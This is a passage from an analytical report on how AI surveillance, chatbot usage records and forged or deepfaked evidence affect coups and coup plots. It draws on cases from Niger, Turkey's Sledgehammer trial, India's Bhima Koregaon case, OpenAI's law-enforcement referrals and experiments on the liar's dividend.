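| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | A lieutenant colonel |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | A captain |
| Niger, 2023 | The commander of the presidential guard |
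| Gabon, 2023 | The commander of the presidential guard |
| Madagascar, 2025 | A colonel backed by the elite CAPSAT unit |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | Soldiers, soon after a disputed election |

In five of the eleven coups, the leader commanded the presidential guard or already held high office. Better monitoring of ordinary officers would have done little to stop these men, but it might have helped against the colonels' coup in Mali in 2020 and the two coups in Burkina Faso. Presidential guards have also saved presidents, as in December 2025, when Benin's guard helped to stop a coup attempt with support from neighbouring countries, according to DW.

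Low surveillance only partly explains these coups. Frantz and colleagues' ratings of digital repression, starting in 2000, cover earlier regimes in several of these countries. Sudan under Omar al-Bashir scored about as high as Iran, and Chad and Gabon scored higher than Russia, while Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau scored low. Outside Africa, Myanmar's earlier military regime scored about as high as China, and the country's generals seized power in February 2021. The ratings end in 2017 and include crude methods such as internet shutdowns, so a high score does not mean that a government could monitor its officers well.

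Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, China and North Korea also scored high and have had no successful coup since 2020. But their rulers had wealth, ruling families or strong parties to protect them, and had seldom faced coups before AI surveillance existed. Eleven coups are too few to separate the effect of AI surveillance from these other influences.

The failed coup in Niger on 29 August 2026 targeted General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard when he himself overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023. The plotters were junior officers and frontline soldiers, some of them from the south-west, where jihadists had inflicted heavy losses on the army. They took hostages at a base in the capital, Niamey, and tried to enter the presidential palace. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) quotes sources who said that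 the presidential guard pushed the soldiers back and later retook the air base with Russian help. AP (2026) cites a state television report that dozens of soldiers had been killed or arrested.

Tchiani therefore survived because his guard fought for him. If his services had any warning, it was not enough to stop the attack.

The discontent behind the attack was well known. Ben Hammou recalls in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that in 2025 a junior officer confronted a senior member of the junta over how it was fighting the jihadists. That year, soldiers at a desert garrison mutinied over poor conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. AI could hardly have made the anger clearer, but it might have helped identify which of the many angry soldiers were plotting.

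Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make the most difference in countries that are becoming more autocratic and lack an extensive surveillance apparatus, because these countries can now buy much of one ready-made. But they note that China's system also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which a government cannot buy with the software. A weak government that buys cameras may still have nobody in the barracks whom soldiers trust.

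### Rival services and their data

Regimes that guard against coups often divide intelligence among rival services. AI works best when it can combine many kinds of records, but a service that hands over its records loses some of its value to the ruler.

Security agencies that don't share data can end up with many more false alarms. In the earlier example of an army with ten plotters, a test on phone records flagged 500 loyal officers, and adding a test on bank records cut that to five, provided that the tests made unrelated mistakes. If military counterintelligence holds the phone records, the interior ministry holds the bank records, and neither will share, each is left with a list of about 510 officers, 98% of whom are loyal.

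Rival officials could also use a long list of suspects against each other. A security service could investigate only the flagged officers who belong to a rival's faction, and justify each case with a genuine computer result. The rival could do the same. The ruler would find it hard to tell an honest warning from a factional attack, and might remove loyal commanders in response to either.

The ruler could ask both services for their complete lists and compare them himself, which would leave about 15 names, ten of them plotters. But a service with plotters among its own members could leave them off its list. To prevent this, he would need a small staff with direct access to all the records, and that staff would also become dangerous. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight.

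Spreading surveillance tools among several services could therefore lower the risk of a coup but worsen factional conflict. Plotters from different services would have to evade more watchers, but each service could also collect damaging information about the others and might strike first if it feared exposure. Such rivalry can be very destructive even without AI. In Sudan, General Burhan and his deputy, Mohammed Hamdan Daglo, who led a separate paramilitary force, were allies in the 2021 coup. Their forces have been at war since April 2023, and the fighting has killed tens of thousands of people, according to The Standard's *Africa coups*.

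The winner of a struggle between factions also takes over the surveillance system. DFRLab's *Digital Authoritarianism* reported in March 2026 that Venezuela's surveillance system was still fully operational despite changes in the country's leadership.

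## AI companies' usage records as evidence of plotting

AI companies hold some of the records that might expose a plot. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot sends their requests to the company that runs it, which usually keeps them. Plotters who use a chatbot instead of human planners therefore leave a written record with that company. This raises t, the chance in the exposure formula that using AI gives the plot away.

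### What a company keeps and who reads it

OpenAI divides its usage records into content, meaning the text and files that users send and receive, and non-content, such as names, email addresses and payment details. Telephone metadata can show that two officers spoke, while a chatbot's records might include the speech they planned to broadcast. Some messaging services encrypt conversations so that even the operator can't read them, but OpenAI can read its users' chats. Pfefferkorn argues in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that any company that stores readable data will eventually receive government requests for it.

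OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence:

1. Automated systems scan messages and behaviour. They include classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, and AI models that reason about it.
2. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
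3. The most serious cases get a fuller investigation against set criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

This standard suits a planned shooting better than a coup. Plotters may spend months drafting decrees and working out who commands which unit, and they may hope to take power without violence. Reviewers could still ban them, because OpenAI prohibits illicit activity as well as violence. But OpenAI tells only the user about most bans, even those for violence. Such a ban would warn a plotter that he had attracted attention without alerting the security service.

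OpenAI's newer safeguards could have the same effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

### Legal demands and voluntary referrals

A government can demand usage records from an AI company, or the company can volunteer them. Under OpenAI's policy, American authorities need a subpoena, court order or similar document for non-content data and a search warrant or its equivalent for content. OpenAI may also disclose data without any of these if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

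Demands have risen quickly. The table combines OpenAI's figures for late 2024 with figures from its later reports, including its *Trust & transparency* page, and from the reports of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Requests received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
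| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months, but it is still tiny compared with the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million weekly ChatGPT users.

The companies do not always hand over data. OpenAI provided it for 62 of the 75 content requests in that period, 146 of the 224 non-content requests, and only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received but only seven of the 20 non-content requests. The figures don't show whether it refused the others or had nothing to give.

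Conversations may now reach the police more often through voluntary referrals than through government requests. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Governments had sent it 146 content requests in the previous six months. The two counts may overlap in future, since police who receive a referral can then seek a warrant for the rest of the record.

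Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry.

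The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators his prompts but not ChatGPT's replies. Missing replies could matter in a coup case too, because a question about seizing a radio station might look like plotting unless investigators can see that ChatGPT's previous answer was a chapter of a novel.

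### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

In 2025 the Forbes journalist Thomas Brewster reported the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. American investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several websites that shared images of child sexual abuse. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and passed on some of his prompts and the answers. The investigators gave OpenAI this text and asked who had written the prompts, what else he had discussed with ChatGPT, and how he had paid. OpenAI apparently complied.

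Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. The prompts and answers were so distinctive that they were very unlikely to lead to the wrong person, and the investigators already had good reason to suspect whoever wrote the prompts. She worries more about what she calls reverse prompt warrants, which would be used to identify every user who had typed certain text. Courts have already allowed similar searches of Google's records.

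The same distinction would apply to a coup plot. An informer who had seen a plotter's AI-written plan could supply a few exact sentences, and the company might trace them to an account. A security service without an informer might instead ask for the names of everyone who had asked about the presidential guard, and receive a list of journalists, students and worried local residents. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify the accounts "unambiguously", but Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply this rule to a prompt that many people had used.

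### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, says automated systems had flagged conversations about scenarios involving gun violence.

Human reviewers considered the account and decided not to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that they had not found "credible and imminent planning". Some employees had seen signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to notify the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*.

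The software found the right person, but OpenAI did not give her name to the police because her case fell below its threshold for reporting. After OpenAI banned her, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but discovered that account only after the authorities had released her name.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Users no longer need to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to consider them dangerous, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. Whether a referral would have prevented the shooting is unknown, because the police would have had to act on it months in advance. But the change does show that the same conversation could lead to a ban one year and a visit from the police the next.

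Governments can also push for a lower threshold. Canadian ministers told OpenAI to improve its safety protocols quickly or face legislation (Carrier Management, 2026). The AI minister then asked the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see it, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

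In June the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission. GALA, a network of law firms, notes in *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* that the commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police. Fines for breaking the new rules could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Even if the guidance were not binding, a company facing fines this large would have a strong reason to report doubtful cases.

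These are a democracy's responses to a massacre, but a ruler who feared his officers could use the same methods. He could ask a company to search its previously flagged records for signs of disloyalty, and punish it for any plotter it failed to report.

### A security operation exposed by its own paperwork

Usage records can also expose the people who hunt dissidents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon after became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

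The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on a much larger effort, which the reports called "cyber special operations". They mentioned 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake social media accounts, and more than 100 tactics for pressuring critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The user said operators once posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident.

OpenAI's investigators compared these claims with what they could find on the public internet. They found the anti-Takaichi campaign's unusual hashtag on several sites, along with traces of an earlier campaign that had spread false news of a dissident's death. They could not confirm many other claims, and officials who report to their superiors have reason to exaggerate. A usage record is good evidence of what somebody typed, but not of whether it is true. Claims about a coup plot would be harder to check, because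 the plot may leave few public traces before the plotters act.

One user thus revealed an operation that employed hundreds of people by asking for help with editing. A service looking for coup plotters could make the same mistake. A counterintelligence officer who asked a foreign chatbot to summarise his list of suspects would be giving the list to a foreign company. Exposure would probably harm the service less than it would harm plotters, who might all go to prison, but it could warn the suspects.

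None of the cases described here concerns a coup, and no AI company appears to have announced that its records exposed one. The Chinese case is the closest to a political plot, but the operators wanted to discredit a foreign politician and silence critics, not seize power. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also deals with propaganda, for a supposed think tank whose index of national "sovereignty" favored Russia.

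A coup case could still exist without the public knowing, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not break down the government requests they receive by type of crime. They must also report US national security demands separately and only as ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic received between 0 and 99 in all of 2024.

### Providers abroad and models on private hardware

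The records a security service wants may be in another country. OpenAI serves most of its users through an American company, and those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish one. Nigerian investigators who wanted a colonel's chats would therefore have to apply to the American company. OpenAI may accept a foreign order directly if it is valid in the country that issued it and consistent with American law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the government has to use a legal assistance treaty or a similar arrangement, which is usually slow.

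Two of OpenAI's rules could also hinder investigators. The company tells users about a government demand before handing over their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which the warning could endanger someone. A security service that did not obtain a secrecy order might therefore alert the plotters. Records may also be deleted in the normal course of business. Authorities can ask OpenAI's American company to preserve them for 90 days, and then for another 90, but must first know whose records to preserve.

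These rules give some protection to people who plot against a dictator, since OpenAI could refuse his request for their records on human rights grounds. Plotters who used a domestic provider would have less protection, because the dictator can arrest its staff. Even with an American provider, a plan that involved killing people might meet the standard for emergency disclosure, no matter how bad the government they meant to overthrow was.

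Referrals can also let a third country decide whether a threatened government is warned. In the Brazilian case, the FBI learned of the danger before Brazil's government did. If OpenAI found a coup plot in an allied or hostile state and referred it to the FBI, American officials could make that decision. The United States warned Gorbachev of a plot in 1991 but helped the generals who overthrew Diem in 1963.

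Plotters can avoid all these companies by using a model that runs on their own computers. The Chinese user's reports described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese models that anyone can download. OpenAI learned of this only because the user mentioned it in ChatGPT. A model run privately leaves no records with a provider, but the computer may store the conversations. Investigators could find them there after an arrest, as they found chats on Colonel Ma'aji's phone in Nigeria.

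This lowers the average value of t. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that companies would detect and report 20% of the plots whose members used their chatbots, but that only a third of plots relied on such a service. The average t would be just under 7%, which is below the 8% at which five plotters lost their advantage over twenty in the earlier example with improved monitoring. Plotters who avoid these services are probably more careful in other ways too.

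### Students, novelists and plotters

Very few of the people who ask a chatbot about coups are planning one. The rest include students writing essays, novelists writing fiction, and citizens of unstable countries who want to know what is happening outside. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because people discuss violence in fictional, historical and political contexts.

Suppose that a million users a year discuss how coups work and ten of them are plotters. If reviewers refer nine of the ten plotters to the police, and mistakenly refer one in a thousand of the other users, the police receive about 1,009 names, and fewer than 1% of them belong to plotters. At the minimum rate OpenAI announced for one quarter, it would make fewer than 1,009 referrals in a year, even counting violence of every kind.

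Conversations contain more information than the phone records and scores discussed earlier, so reviewers may spot plotters more accurately from them. Someone who describes his own battalion, names its officers and asks what to do on Thursday is easier to identify as a plotter than someone who merely phones his colleagues a lot. But a plotter can claim to be writing a novel. The reviewers also work for a company that may know nothing about the country, so they might not recognise the battalion's name.

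Like phone records, usage records are likely to help most once investigators have a suspect. They could then show when he began planning, what he asked for and perhaps whom he meant to recruit, but not what his colleagues knew. If one officer in a group had asked a chatbot to draft a decree, a court that treated the others as guilty by association would repeat the mistake Turkish courts made with users of the ByLock messaging app.

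### Who controls the records

If a government can compel the company to hand over its records, the incumbent gains, whether or not he holds office lawfully. A president preparing a self-coup could demand the records of opposition politicians, judges' assistants or officers he considered unreliable. In a democracy, he would face constitutional limits on searches, and the company could resist. But Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at protesters, and whether its chief executive's close ties to the Trump administration might affect how it responds to federal demands.

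The president's own aides might use commercial chatbots too, and the records of their use could be just as revealing. But under its referral rules, OpenAI sends warnings to law enforcement, which in this case might answer to the president. The company would need to warn someone else, such as a court, a legislature or the press. OpenAI did make the Chinese operation public, but a company may find it easier to expose a foreign police force than the government that regulates it.

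Under OpenAI's published process, the company's systems flag conversations, its staff review them, and the company decides whether to call the police. Plotters who ran an AI company with such a process could exempt their own accounts from review or have the records deleted. Unless technical controls or other employees stopped them, they could also read what officials and officers asked the company's models. That would give them more insight into officials' private thinking than most security services have had, and could show them whether anyone suspected them.

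Employees are the most obvious check on a company's leaders. OpenAI staff urged their leaders to report the Tumbler Ridge account, but the leaders did not. The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute, but only after the shooting. AI systems that refused to help the leaders or informed on them might be another check, if the leaders could not retrain them.

Outsiders see much less. By April 2026, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Protocols describe what reviewers should do with a flagged conversation, so they would not reveal that an executive's conversations had never reached the reviewers. OpenAI plans to publish safety reports every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that the company will decide which findings are meaningful enough to include.

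A court could order the company to produce its leaders' usage records, but the police would first need grounds for suspicion. They would then depend on the suspects' own staff to find the right files and hand over complete copies. An engineer willing to tell the police what was missing could help them more than the court order.

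## Fabricated plots and synthetic media: forensic cases and experiments

AI makes it easier to forge records that incriminate someone, because it can write a plausible plan or imitate a general's voice. A government, or a faction inside it, can invent a plot and arrest its rivals for it. Plotters or outsiders can fake a coup to cause confusion. The leaders of an AI company might delete records that incriminate them. Guilty people can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and the benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend.

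The best-documented forgery cases, which do not depend on AI, show how examiners detect forgeries and how long courts can ignore their findings.

### The Sledgehammer files in Turkey

In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper Taraf reported that army officers had planned in 2003 to overthrow the newly elected government. The alleged plan, Sledgehammer (Balyoz in Turkish), included bombing an Istanbul mosque and detaining politicians and journalists. The Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Sencer Başat and others* (2014) records that a journalist gave prosecutors discs, ten voice tapes and 2,229 pages of documents. The coup plans were on two CDs, numbered 11 and 17. Prosecutors charged 367 people, and in September 2012 an Istanbul court convicted 325 of them.

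By then the defence had strong evidence of forgery. In *The Plot Against the Generals*, Rodrik (2014) describes how he and his wife compared the files with public information. One file, supposedly saved in 2003, contained the name Yeni Recordati, which a drug company took only after an Italian firm bought it in 2008. Rodrik is the son-in-law of the lead defendant, General Çetin Doğan, so he was not a neutral source, but anyone could check when the company took that name.

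Doğan's lawyer also hired an American forensics firm. Arsenal Consulting's *Preliminary Report* (2012) relied on data inside the files that a reader would not normally see:

1. According to their recorded dates, 67 documents were last saved in 2002 and 2003. All of them contained references to Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft first released to the public in mid-2006, in a test version of Office 2007.
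2. Nine PowerPoint files dated February 2003 contained 6,274 references to a file format that its designers finalised in late 2006.
3. Whoever made the two CDs had written each in a single session, so one file from 2006 was enough to show that the whole disc was no older than that.

Arsenal concluded that someone had forged the dates of at least 76 documents and of both discs. Cherne, an examiner, also tested the alternative explanation that an older version of Office might have contained Calibri. According to Boston University, she spent weeks questioning Microsoft staff and trying versions people would have used in 2003.

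The trial court was not persuaded. It said a document burned to a CD in 2003 would look different on a computer running Office 2007, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces*. That might explain what appears on a screen, but Arsenal had found the references in exact copies of the discs' data. Rodrik says the judges repeatedly refused to appoint experts to look for tampering.

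In December 2010, after an anonymous tip, prosecutors searched the Gölcük naval base and found a near-copy of one CD under the floorboards, along with a hard drive containing more plans. This seemed to answer the objection that nobody had traced the CDs to the armed forces, but a forger with helpers on a base can hide files there. Rodrik describes a non-commissioned officer in Kayseri who confessed in 2009 to planting forged documents on an air base's computer system. The man said a contact in the Gülen movement had given him the files and told him to use another soldier's account.

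### How the convictions collapsed

An appeals court upheld 237 of the convictions in October 2013. Three months later, Turkey's state research body, TÜBİTAK, found that someone had altered the dates of key files on the Gölcük drive, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Key evidence in Turkey’s Balyoz coup case ‘fabricated,’ expert report says*. An earlier report by three TÜBİTAK experts had seemed to authenticate the CDs.

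In June 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that the trial's handling of digital data and testimony had violated the defendants' rights. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top Turkish court paves way for retrial of Balyoz coup case convicts* reports that the court ordered a new trial. Şahin's *Court acquits all 236 suspects in Sledgehammer coup trial* (2015) reports that the prosecutor at the retrial himself asked for acquittals because an expert report had shown the digital evidence to be false. JURIST's *Turkish court acquits 62 officers jailed for 2003 coup plot* (2015) reports that an Istanbul court acquitted the remaining 62 officers a week later.

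The main forensic findings had been available since 2012, but the politics had changed. Prime Minister Erdoğan had fallen out with the Gülen movement, and his circle had begun to talk of fabricated evidence. Rodrik suspects the movement's sympathisers in the police and judiciary of the forgery. Erdoğan had appeared to vouch in 2010 that the plot was real, but that does not show that he knew of the forgery. His government later blamed the same movement for the coup attempt of 2016. If both accusations are correct, a faction fabricated a plot to remove its rivals from the army and later took part in a coup attempt itself.

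Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s top appeals court upholds sentences of 6 retired officers* reports that after the acquittals, six men, including Doğan, eventually received prison sentences, which the court upheld. The journalist's collection had included genuine military recordings as well as the forged CDs, so proving the forgery did not settle every question about what the officers had discussed.

### Letters on a laptop in India

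The Sledgehammer forgers got dates wrong, while the dispute in India's Bhima Koregaon case is about how files reached a computer. After violence at a commemoration in the village of Bhima Koregaon in January 2018, police arrested activists, lawyers and academics and accused them of working with banned Maoist insurgents. Much of the case rested on letters from activist Rona Wilson's laptop, including one about killing Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The accused were civilians, so this was not an alleged coup, but someone could frame an officer in the same way.

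In 2020 the magazine The Caravan examined a copy of Wilson's hard disk and found malware that gave an outsider control of the computer, according to The Polis Project's *How an unsophisticated malware attack became India's biggest state-sponsored cybercrime*. Arsenal Consulting (2021) then concluded that an attacker had access to the laptop for just over 22 months and aimed to watch Wilson and deliver incriminating documents.

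The Wire's *Incriminating Letters Were ‘Planted’ on Rona Wilson’s Laptop* explains how Arsenal found that an attacker had put at least ten letters in a hidden folder on the laptop. Wilson had clicked on what he thought was a Dropbox link in an email, which installed a program called NetWire. The program kept encrypted logs of what it recorded, such as his passwords and the emails he was writing. Arsenal built tools to find and decrypt these logs, and recovered some from 57 days, the last of which was the day police seized the laptop.

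The Register (2021) reports that Arsenal reached a similar conclusion about the laptop of another defendant, Surendra Gadling, and traced the infection to an email from February 2016.

Three outside experts who reviewed the Wilson report for The Washington Post considered its conclusions valid, according to SabrangIndia's *Bhima Koregaon case*. NewsClick's *Bhima Koregaon* quotes an official of the National Investigation Agency, which was handling the case, as calling the report an attempt to tarnish the investigation. He also said that nothing in a forensic laboratory's report from Pune suggested planted evidence. The Wilson and Pune reports may not contradict each other, since an examiner who never decrypted the malware's logs could easily miss what Arsenal found. The Polis Project describes the attacker as state-supported. Arsenal found that the attacker had extensive resources, which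 is consistent with state support but does not identify anyone.

In January 2025 the Bombay High Court released Wilson on bail because he had spent more than six years in jail without a trial. It did not decide who had put the letters on his laptop.

AI would help forgers most by catching anachronisms like those Rodrik and his wife found. A language model could check a forged plan for companies and organisations that did not yet exist on the plan's supposed date, although defence lawyers could run the same check. A language model's writing skill does little to hide how a planted file reached a computer, which is often the forgery's weak point. Better writing would not have removed the malware logs from Wilson's laptop.

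### Faked coups and a doubted president

On 9 December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video in which reporters announced that a colonel had seized power in France. It drew more than 12 million views. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) reports that President Emmanuel Macron tried to have the video removed, but Facebook told him it did not break its rules. The teenager deleted it after French journalists contacted him. He had hoped to earn money from advertising and made seven euros.

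View counts do not measure how many people believed a false report, and people in France could see for themselves that there was no coup. A false report might do more harm in a country where coups are common. In May 2025, false rumours spread that soldiers had overthrown President Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire, but no coup followed. DAIDAC's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* found that one man shared more than 110 posts on X in three days and claimed that Ouattara was captured or dead.

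Such a fake would be most useful to plotters in the first hours of a real attempt. If Naunihal Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win, a convincing video of the army chief surrendering could help the plotters more than another battalion. It would have to fool the remaining units only until they had chosen a side. But the government could broadcast fakes too, and commanders who expected them might trust only a phone call from someone they knew.

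A genuine video can also cause trouble, as happened in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. He looked stiff in his New Year address, and some opponents called it a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation. A week later, on 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising, which loyal forces defeated within hours. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, write that the deepfake allegation helped to spur the attempt. That may overstate its role, because the soldiers complained in their broadcast that the address had increased doubts about Bongo's fitness to govern, and people could have those doubts whether they thought the video was fake or thought he looked ill.

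### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians gain by calling a true story fake. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript.

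The researchers then randomly varied the politician's supposed reply. In the main comparison, some participants saw no reply. Others read a reply claiming that nobody can tell what is true any more, or one blaming political opponents for spreading a false story. All participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

| False claim by the politician | After reading about the scandal | After watching the video |
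| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can tell what is true | Support rose by 0.19 to 0.24 standard deviations | No significant effect |
| Opponents are spreading lies | Support rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations | No significant effect in 2021; a rise of 0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw either false claim, the figure was 32% to 34%. The claims did not reduce general trust in the media, and fact-checking could cancel the politician's gain.

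The small effect for video may not last. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in 2021 to 8% by late 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, report a larger effect from an experiment in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, both slurring their words and allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, and at about 3 after the apology.

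These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues showed every group a reply, so the apology may have lowered the scores by confirming the drunkenness. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference.

In the same study, people were poor at recognising genuine video. Even participants who had read an apology in which the subject admitted to the recording rated one of the two real clips at 4.1 on average, on a scale where 1 meant unmanipulated, 4 undecided and 7 manipulated.

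Specialists are better at identifying fabricated recordings when they have time, but an investigation may take longer than a coup. Full Fact asked analysts at the human rights organisation WITNESS about a video of a speech by Captain Ibrahim Traoré, and concluded that it was almost certainly AI-generated (*Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*). Full Fact rated a different clip, of Macron, false because he had not said the words, without establishing whether AI had produced the audio. Who said the words also matters more to a court than which software made the recording.

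All these experiments tested how voters judge embarrassing remarks. Nobody has tested how a general's claim that a recording of his own plot is a deepfake would affect judges or army officers. They would have much more at stake than the voters, and might have other evidence to compare with the recording.

### Who gains from forgery and doubt

Easier forgery helps a ruler who controls the courts, but perhaps less than one would expect. The Sledgehammer files were full of mistakes, including anachronisms, and the court still convicted 325 people. A ruler whose judges accept such documents doesn't need AI to improve them. He might need better forgeries to persuade people he does not control, such as foreign governments or the officers who must carry out the arrests.

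Foreign officials can be hard to fool. Rodrik recounts that in 2005 a man connected with the Gülen movement gave the American ambassador in Ankara, Eric Edelman, what he said was a leaked Turkish coup plan. The embassy examined it and found it was a forgery. In 1991 the American ambassador in Moscow received a true warning in much the same way. If embassies come to expect convincing forgeries, they may hesitate to pass on a true warning.

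Invented plots can also lose credibility at home. Burkina Faso's junta announced in January 2026 that it had foiled another attempt to kill Traoré, and state television broadcast confessions for four days. Seneweb's *Confessions, money, and foreign actors* (2026) quotes an analyst who counted a foiled plot every four to six months and warned that people stop believing such claims. Another noted that no trials or convictions had followed. The plot may still have been real, since Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022 and the second brought Traoré to power. Private forgers make it harder to tell which claims are true. Dubawa's *Facebook video showing Traore’s aide exposing coup, AI-generated* reports that the aide who "reveals" a €500,000 bribe in one video does not appear to exist.

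A hypothetical example shows how forgeries can make genuine evidence harder to rely on. Suppose the security service of the earlier army with ten plotters receives genuine recordings of five of them, one each. If a rival faction forges one recording of a loyal officer, five of the six recordings are genuine. If forgery becomes so easy that the faction makes 45 forgeries instead of one, only 10% of the recordings are genuine. A laboratory test that rejected 90% of the forgeries, and mistakenly rejected 10% of the genuine recordings, would leave about nine recordings, half of them forged.

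A careful ruler would then have to discount true warnings, which helps plotters, while a ruthless one could use whichever recordings suited him. Doubt about recordings helps defendants, innocent or guilty, only in courts where judges are willing to consider it.

Statistical evidence suggests that disinformation helps autocrats against rivals within their own regimes. Yoo and Moon studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that leaders were more likely to survive where the regime used more online disinformation. They argue that it helps rulers justify purges and discourages members of the elite from organising. Their data cover disinformation in general rather than invented plots, and end before AI made convincing fake video cheap to produce. The correlation may also arise because secure rulers are better at running propaganda.

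### Signed records and independent examiners

Hashes and digital signatures can make evidence harder to fake. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A digital signature uses a secret key to show who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since.

Arsenal used hashes to confirm that it was examining exact copies of the Sledgehammer discs, but matching hashes could not show whether the original discs were forged. A hash proves a file's age only if someone lodged it with a trustworthy outsider when the file was created. If armies regularly lodged the hashes of their planning files with a court, nobody could later add a backdated plan to the official archive undetected. Prosecutors could still say that the plotters had kept their plans elsewhere, since real plotters would do so.

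Signatures have a similar weakness. The man in Kayseri was told to use another soldier's account, and Wilson's attacker could have signed files with any key stored on Wilson's laptop. In both cases, a signature would have pointed to the victim. The security services also hold their own keys, so trusting a signed surveillance log means trusting the people who run the system.

Independent examiners can look for what signatures miss if they get a complete copy of the original data early enough. In both Turkey and India, the reports came after defendants had spent long periods in jail. Access depends on law as much as on technique. In May 2026 Turkey's Constitutional Court struck down rules on copying data and seizing devices, although Bianet's *Top court annuls rules allowing police to seize digital devices* notes that the decision takes effect only after nine months. The court objected on privacy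 grounds because the rules did not say how long police could keep irrelevant data or when they had to destroy it. According to Turkish Minute (2026), some lawyers also expect to use the ruling to challenge the handling of digital evidence, including in the ByLock cases.

Neither method would have helped much in Gabon. A signature on the New Year address could have shown that it came from the president's office, but the doubters suspected that office of hiding his condition. Bongo could have answered them better by appearing in person.

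## Legal limits on watching soldiers, officials and politicians in democracies

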